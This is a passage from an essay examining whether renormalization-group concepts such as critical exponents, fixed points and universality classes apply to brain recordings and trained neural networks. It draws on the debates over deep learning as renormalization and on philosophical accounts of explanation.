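N is the number of neurons, and Δ measures how widely the covariances between pairs of neurons vary relative to their mean. With N set to 10,000 for every region, the average was 0.978 ± 0.009.

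For any fixed Δ, the λ given by the formula approaches 1 as N grows. With Δ at 0.23, for example, λ is 0.84 for 200 neurons, 0.978 for 10,000 and 0.998 for a million. Morales and colleagues have a good reason to choose a large N, because each recording contains only a small part of its region, but the closeness to the edge depends partly on that choice.

They also simulated a network of simple linear units with random connections, close to the edge of instability and without shared inputs. It reproduced the mouse exponents about as well as the hidden-input model did. (The table has no silence value for this network, whose units have no true silent state.)

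| System | Variance | Silence | Correlation time | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, three mice | 1.40 to 1.73 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Average of 16 mouse brain regions | 1.38 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Unconnected neurons with hidden inputs | 1.37 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Random network near instability | 1.28 | – | 0.21 | 0.78 |

One of these models has shared inputs but no connections, and the other has the reverse. A real brain region has both, and we can't tell from the exponents which model is closer to the brain. Morales and colleagues accept that hidden inputs may affect the exponents and call for models that combine shared inputs with connections.

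### Two classes of spiking network

*Phase transitions in in vivo or in vitro populations of spiking neurons* (Brinkman, 2025) instead starts with a model of spiking neurons and calculates its exponents using RG. In the model, a neuron's voltage leaks back towards a resting value and shifts when a connected neuron fires, and the voltage determines the neuron's chance of firing. Distance means little in such a network, so Brinkman coarse-grains by averaging over fluctuations in patterns of activity determined by the matrix of connections.

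The two classes differ in whether a silent network has to stay silent. Brain tissue in a dish (in vitro) receives little outside input. In Brinkman's model of it, no neuron can fire once every voltage is below a threshold. This puts the network in the directed-percolation class, which also appeared in the theory of avalanches in random artificial networks. In an intact brain (in vivo), input from other regions always gives every neuron some chance of firing. The transition is then between having one intermediate level of activity and having two possible levels, high or low, like a magnet that has to point up or down. Brinkman's in vivo networks belong to the same class as fluids and one-axis magnets.

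A simple approximation that ignores random fluctuations shows how the difference arises. Let u be the distance of the average voltage from its critical value after a brief stimulation of the whole network. At the critical point:

- In vitro, u falls at a rate proportional to u², so after a long time t it is proportional to 1/t.
- In vivo, u falls at a rate proportional to u³, so it is eventually proportional to 1/√t.

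The u² term disappears in vivo because the critical point lies where the curve of firing rate against voltage is steepest, and a smooth curve has no curvature at its steepest point. In vitro, the curve is steepest at the threshold, where it starts abruptly from zero and is already bending, so the term remains. Random fluctuations can change both exponents, so Brinkman needed the RG.

Brinkman's theory derives universality classes, states which property determines a network's class, and predicts exponents that an experiment could contradict. So far, Brinkman has checked it only against simulations. The theory also assumes that connections are equally strong in both directions, which is often untrue of real connections. Inhibition may complicate the classification too. *Unconventional criticality, scaling breakdown, and diverse universality classes in the Wilson-Cowan model* (2023) describes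 up to eight types of transition into silence in a model with both excitation and inhibition. We also can't directly assign the mouse recordings to one of Brinkman's classes, because the variance exponent from pairing neurons is not one of the exponents the theory predicts.

### Using the procedure on artificial networks

A power law under coarse-graining can have several causes, so one matching exponent is not enough to show that circuits form a class. Researchers can also test scaling relations, which predict one exponent from others, and the mouse data allow one such test. If correlation times grow as K^z and eigenvalues as K^μ, the correlation time of a pattern of activity should grow as its eigenvalue to the power z/μ. For the three mice this predicts 0.23, 0.23 and 0.41, and Meshulam and colleagues measured 0.37 ± 0.04, 0.32 ± 0.17 and 0.28 ± 0.13. The predictions are consistent with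 the measurements once we allow for the errors in z and μ, but those errors are too large to make this a demanding test.

A control model would matter even more for artificial networks than for brains. Neuroscientists have to guess at hidden inputs, but every neuron in a layer of a language model certainly responds to the same text, so scaling in the layer's activity might come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Researchers could help separate the two by running the same text through an untrained copy of the model, or by simulating unconnected units that respond to simple properties of the text. They can also choose the text, so they can control the inputs in a way that neuroscientists cannot.

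*Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) uses the pairing procedure in a study of both kinds of network. Morales and colleagues describe a related experiment with a reservoir network, in which training changes only the output connections. The network classified images best when it was just below the edge of instability, and its eigenvalues then followed a power law similar to that of image-related activity in the mouse visual cortex. But because training didn't change the internal connections, this scaling can't be evidence about learned circuits.

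## Whether the physics notion fits trained networks

Researchers can run the pairing procedure on any large enough recording of neurons, whether or not the system has a fixed point. The renormalization group (RG) works for fluids and magnets partly because they have a natural scale, forces that act mostly between neighbours, and enormous numbers of similar parts. Researchers have argued since 2014 about whether deep networks are similar enough to these systems for the RG to explain them too.

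### The dispute over deep learning as renormalization

The argument began with *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014), which studied stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), an early kind of network that learns to imitate its data without labels. An RBM has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. Its weights give an energy E(v, h) to every combination of visible values v and hidden values h, and lower-energy combinations are more probable. Training adjusts the weights until the visible values have nearly the same probabilities as in the data. The hidden values then serve as the data for the next RBM in the stack.

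A version of the RG by the physicist Leo Kadanoff has a similar layout. It starts with the arrows v of a magnet with energy H(v), adds a smaller set of block arrows h, and links the two sets with a function T(v, h). Summing over the original arrows gives the energy H′ of the blocks:

e^(−H′(h)) = sum over v of e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The step is exact if the sum of e^(T(v,h)) over h equals 1 for every v, a requirement called the trace condition. Mehta and Schwab connected the two methods by defining T(v, h) as H(v) − E(v, h). H(v) then cancels in the formula, and H′ becomes the energy of the RBM's hidden units. Under this definition, the trace condition means that the RBM reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly.

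The algebra is correct, but it holds for any Boltzmann machine, as Mehta and Schwab themselves point out. The trace condition is also easy to meet without summarising anything. Suppose e^(T(v,h)) is the probability of getting the pattern h by tossing fair coins. These probabilities add up to 1 for every v, so the condition holds, yet the block arrows contain no information about the magnet. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) also constructs examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations but do not perform an RG flow. The later claim that pruning is an RG scheme has a similar weakness.

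Mehta and Schwab also gave two examples. For a line of arrows with a force J between neighbours, they designed a network by hand in which each layer removes every second arrow. The new force follows from

tanh(new J) = (tanh J)²

J starts at 1, falls to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11, and approaches a fixed point at zero, where the arrows are independent. This network carries out the RG exactly, but only because the researchers chose its weights.

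In the other example, Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a two-dimensional model magnet just above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the magnet, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as they would in block coarse-graining. A penalty pushed many weights to zero, but the design did not specify which arrows were neighbours. This is better evidence than the algebra, though the comparison was qualitative and included no critical exponents.

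De Mello Koch and colleagues compared a single RBM with the RG more precisely, using correlations between units. The RBM's patterns agreed with the RG's at the largest scales but differed at smaller ones. They also found that the temperature changed differently.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, challenged the mapping itself. They argued that a coarse-graining step can preserve a magnet's free energy, a single number, without preserving the probabilities of its arrangements, and they gave an example. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. They correctly pointed out that their mapping relies on the trace condition, which is stricter than preserving the free energy, and that the example violates it. They admitted that the misunderstanding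 might have come from a typo in their 2014 paper that presented the two conditions as equivalent.

It did not address a broader objection, that the RG makes sense only after someone has specified what to predict. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, we need little more than its temperature and can ignore the positions of its molecules. An RBM is trained without any such target, so there is no particular reason to expect it to keep the information a physicist would call relevant.

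### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. Their 2026 paper sets out a research agenda, scale-aware interpretability, that borrows the RG's questions and some of its tools. It distinguishes two kinds of coarse-graining:

- Implicit renormalization is what a network does itself during training or use. The clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. At high noise only the overall composition is visible, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale.
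- Explicit renormalization is what researchers do to a network afterwards, for example by clustering neurons or training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers set the scale themselves, for instance through the size of the SAE's dictionary.

Greenspan and colleagues argue that researchers using an explicit method should not look for finer detail than the network has learned. When a feature splits in a larger dictionary, a good theory would let them determine whether the split reflects the network or only the tool.

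The property researchers want most is separation of scales. They would choose a behaviour to predict and a tolerance ε, then divide a network's activity into relevant and irrelevant parts. Separation of scales would guarantee that no change confined to the irrelevant part could alter the behaviour by more than ε.

This is much stricter than an ablation result, which usually gives the average damage over a set of prompts. A direction that hardly matters on 10,000 test prompts might still matter on a rare one. Small changes can also grow as they pass through a network. If a change grew by 20% per layer, it would be about 237 times as large after 30 layers. In physics, locality helps limit such effects. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also warn about what physicists call dangerously irrelevant features, which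 shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

Separation of scales is a property of a single network, and a network could have it without resembling any other. Universality requires several networks to approach the same fixed point, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that there is "no fundamental reason" why the space of networks should have such points. They add that it is unclear how close a network would have to be to a fixed point to belong to that point's universality class, or whether further training would move the network away.

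### What the RG relies on

Images have a natural scale, the distance between pixels, just as magnets have the distance between their arrows. Lin and colleagues describe a simple model of images whose energy has one term for brightness, one for differences between neighbouring pixels, and others for finer variation. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with its average multiplies their coefficients by b², 1, b⁻² and so on. With blocks two pixels wide, the brightness coefficient quadruples, the second stays the same, and the third falls to a quarter. After a few rounds of averaging, only the first two terms matter.

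Language models have no equally obvious scale. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier forum post on using field theory for interpretability, identifies at least three candidates (width, depth and some scale in the data) and says that the relationships between them are unclear. In the comments, a field theorist asked what the regulator would be for a network and what would justify it. Physicists choose a regulator, such as an upper limit on momentum, before they renormalize a theory, and they can often justify the choice, for instance because the theory holds only at low energies.

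The reply proposed two cutoffs, the ratio of depth to width and a limit on the data, but acknowledged that more work was needed to understand how they fit together. It also pointed out that lattice models need only a coarse-graining rule, which physicists can choose quite freely. That freedom is harmless in physics because many rules lead to the same large-scale theory. Nobody has shown this for trained networks, so the field theorist's demand has not been met.

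Another commenter objected that nothing inside a network determines what matters. If a language model goes off on a tangent and then returns to the topic, whether the tangent is noise depends on what the reader wanted. Lin and colleagues raise a similar objection to RBMs. Greenspan and colleagues address the problem by requiring researchers to name the behaviour and the acceptable error beforehand. This is reasonable, but it makes any class relative to the chosen behaviour. The lack of an agreed scale is a serious gap, though further research might close it.

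Locality is a bigger problem for language models. A line of 1,000 arrows has 999 pairs of neighbours, while attention can link any of the 499,500 pairs of tokens in a text of 1,000. When forces act only between neighbours, coarse-graining usually gives another system with mostly short-range forces, so the description stays simple. Even in physics, a poor choice of coarse-graining rule can introduce many long-range forces. Greenspan and colleagues note that this happens in the exact description of a two-dimensional magnet after some arrows are simply removed. Deleting those forces makes the description simple again but no longer exact.

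One sceptic has argued that full attention may be hard to analyse with the renormalisation group (RG) because it mixes information from many scales. A defender replied that long-range connections only require a different kind of RG. Physicists have theories for magnets with long-range forces, but those forces usually weaken with distance according to a fixed rule, whereas attention depends on the content of the text. Researchers could define closeness by something other than distance, such as correlation, as neuroscientists do. Convolutional image networks are closer to the systems physicists study because their connections are local.

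The RG also works better when a system has many similar parts, whereas attention heads in a language model do different jobs. To make this point, a commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether field theory could tell us anything about a tiger beyond its overall thermodynamics, such as how its tissues differ, even if we had a chemical record of every tiny region of the animal.

The reply compared circuits to impurities in a metal. Physicists start with a theory of the regular metal, then treat the impurities near a point of interest individually and average over the distant ones. Researchers might similarly describe a behaviour as a few circuits plus an averaged background. This could be a good way to interpret a network, but it gives little support to the idea that circuits form universality classes, because researchers would average the background and not the circuits of interest.

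Strictly speaking, sharp phase transitions occur only in infinitely large systems. A magnet with 10²³ atoms is close enough. We could halve its number of atoms about 76 times before only one was left. A billion weights would allow about 30 halvings, but the 29 heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect objects would allow fewer than five. Lin and colleagues mention the related difficulty that coarse-graining a finite grid gives a smaller grid, and so a different kind of object. Physicists avoid this by treating the grid as infinite.

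Very wide networks approach a limit that theorists can analyse. In the simplest version, as *Renormalization Redux* explains, the weights stay close to their random starting values and the network learns no new features. It therefore has no learned circuits to classify. Other versions allow features to form but are harder to analyse. The lack of a large-system limit is manageable for averages over a whole network but much more serious for a circuit with a few dozen parts. Physicists can estimate exponents from small samples by comparing several sizes, and researchers could do something similar with families of models, provided that they can identify the same circuit in each model.

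The most serious gap is that theorists have derived fixed points for random networks and simplified learning curves, but not for trained circuits. Greenspan and colleagues expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they would stop at the scale where they measure its behaviour. This makes sense for interpretability, but it leaves out the part of the theory that determines the exponents. Without a fixed point, the growth rates researchers measure may depend on where they start and stop coarse-graining.

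Greenspan and colleagues suggest the more modest test of whether the ranking of features by relevance stays roughly the same after small changes to the data, starting weights or architecture. A stable ranking would be useful to know about even if no universality class existed.

### When a shared class explains a likeness

Philosophers have debated what the existence of such a class would explain. In 2000, Robert Batterman linked universality to multiple realisability, the idea that very different physical systems can share a higher-level property. The standard example is pain, which humans and octopuses may both feel despite their very different nervous systems. Batterman separated the question of why one system shows a pattern from why many different systems show it. A detailed calculation might explain why one fluid has a β of about 0.326. But a separate calculation for every fluid and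 magnet would not explain why they all share that value, because it would not show, as the RG does, which details could have been different.

Batterman and Collin Rice extended the argument in 2014 to minimal models, which leave out or distort almost everything about the systems they represent. In one of their examples, particles that hop between points on a hexagonal grid collectively flow like a real fluid. Batterman and Rice held that the features shared by the model and the fluid do not by themselves explain the flow, and that an explanation must also show why their differences don't matter. Liu (2024), in *How to do Renormalization*, similarly credits the RG with justifying toy models, because it explains why classes depend on symmetry and dimension and not on the exact forces between atoms. Interpretability researchers often study tiny transformers hoping to understand large ones, but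 they rarely have this kind of justification.

Marc Lange objected in 2015 that Batterman and Rice's account doesn't show why the model explains the fluid and not the other way round, since both belong to the same universality class. He also argued that membership of a class looks like just another shared feature, so their account may be of the kind they rejected. Finally, he denied that an explanation based on shared features must also explain why the systems share them.

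The induction circuits in Pythia and Mamba run the same algorithm, but Mamba has no attention heads and stores the link between two tokens one position later. Assigning both circuits to the same universality class names their similarity, but would explain it only if researchers could also show why these differences don't matter. They might train versions of Mamba that have to store the link at other positions and check whether these versions continue repeated text equally well. They would also need to find a difference that does matter, perhaps by blocking every route through which Mamba can combine neighbouring tokens.

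If Lange is right, it may be enough to say that both models link tokens and look up the links. This shared algorithm explains why each can continue a repeated sequence, and the word "class" adds nothing to that explanation. But to predict whether a third architecture will form the circuit, researchers need the kind of knowledge Batterman had in mind, namely which differences matter.

### Weaker claims that may be enough

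Researchers could also drop the physicists' term and make a claim that needs no fixed point.

| Claim about two circuits | What it can predict | What it gives up compared with a universality class |
|---|---|---|
| Each works in place of the other | Performance on new prompts for the tested tasks | Predictions for untested tasks and networks |
| They run the same abstract algorithm | The effect of swapping intermediate values, and sometimes which inputs cause errors | Predictions of which other networks will learn the algorithm |
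| They are convergent solutions to the same constraints | Which changes to the task, data or architecture will change the circuit | Exact numbers, such as exponents |

Transfer is the easiest claim to test, but it doesn't necessarily sort circuits into classes. It can work in only one direction, as it did between the circuits for writing a string twice and copying it once. Small losses can also add up. Suppose researchers accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. Circuit A might lose 4 points on circuit B's task, and B might lose 4 on C's, while A loses 8 on C's. Then A and B would count as equivalent, as would B and C, but A and C would not.

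A shared algorithm allows more detailed predictions about networks already examined. The Pizza formula for modular addition, for example, predicts which pairs of numbers the network will handle poorly when only one circle remains. Greenspan and colleagues liken separation of scales to causal abstraction, because both involve finding a coarse description that still predicts the effects of interventions. They argue that renormalization would add a scale, a way to move between levels of description, and quantitative bounds on when the description holds. Without these additions, it is unclear whether a larger model uses the algorithm found in a small one.

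Convergence is the closest of these claims to universality because it specifies which differences should matter. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes separately, and biologists explain the resemblance partly by the demands of forming an image. Constraints on networks can be equally definite. For example, a model with only one attention layer can't form the usual induction circuit, however long it trains.

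However, constraints often allow several solutions. For instance, the networks that learned to combine reorderings used different representations from one random seed to the next. Researchers need to name the constraints before they compare the networks, just as they need to choose the level of description beforehand, and to predict which networks will form a different circuit.
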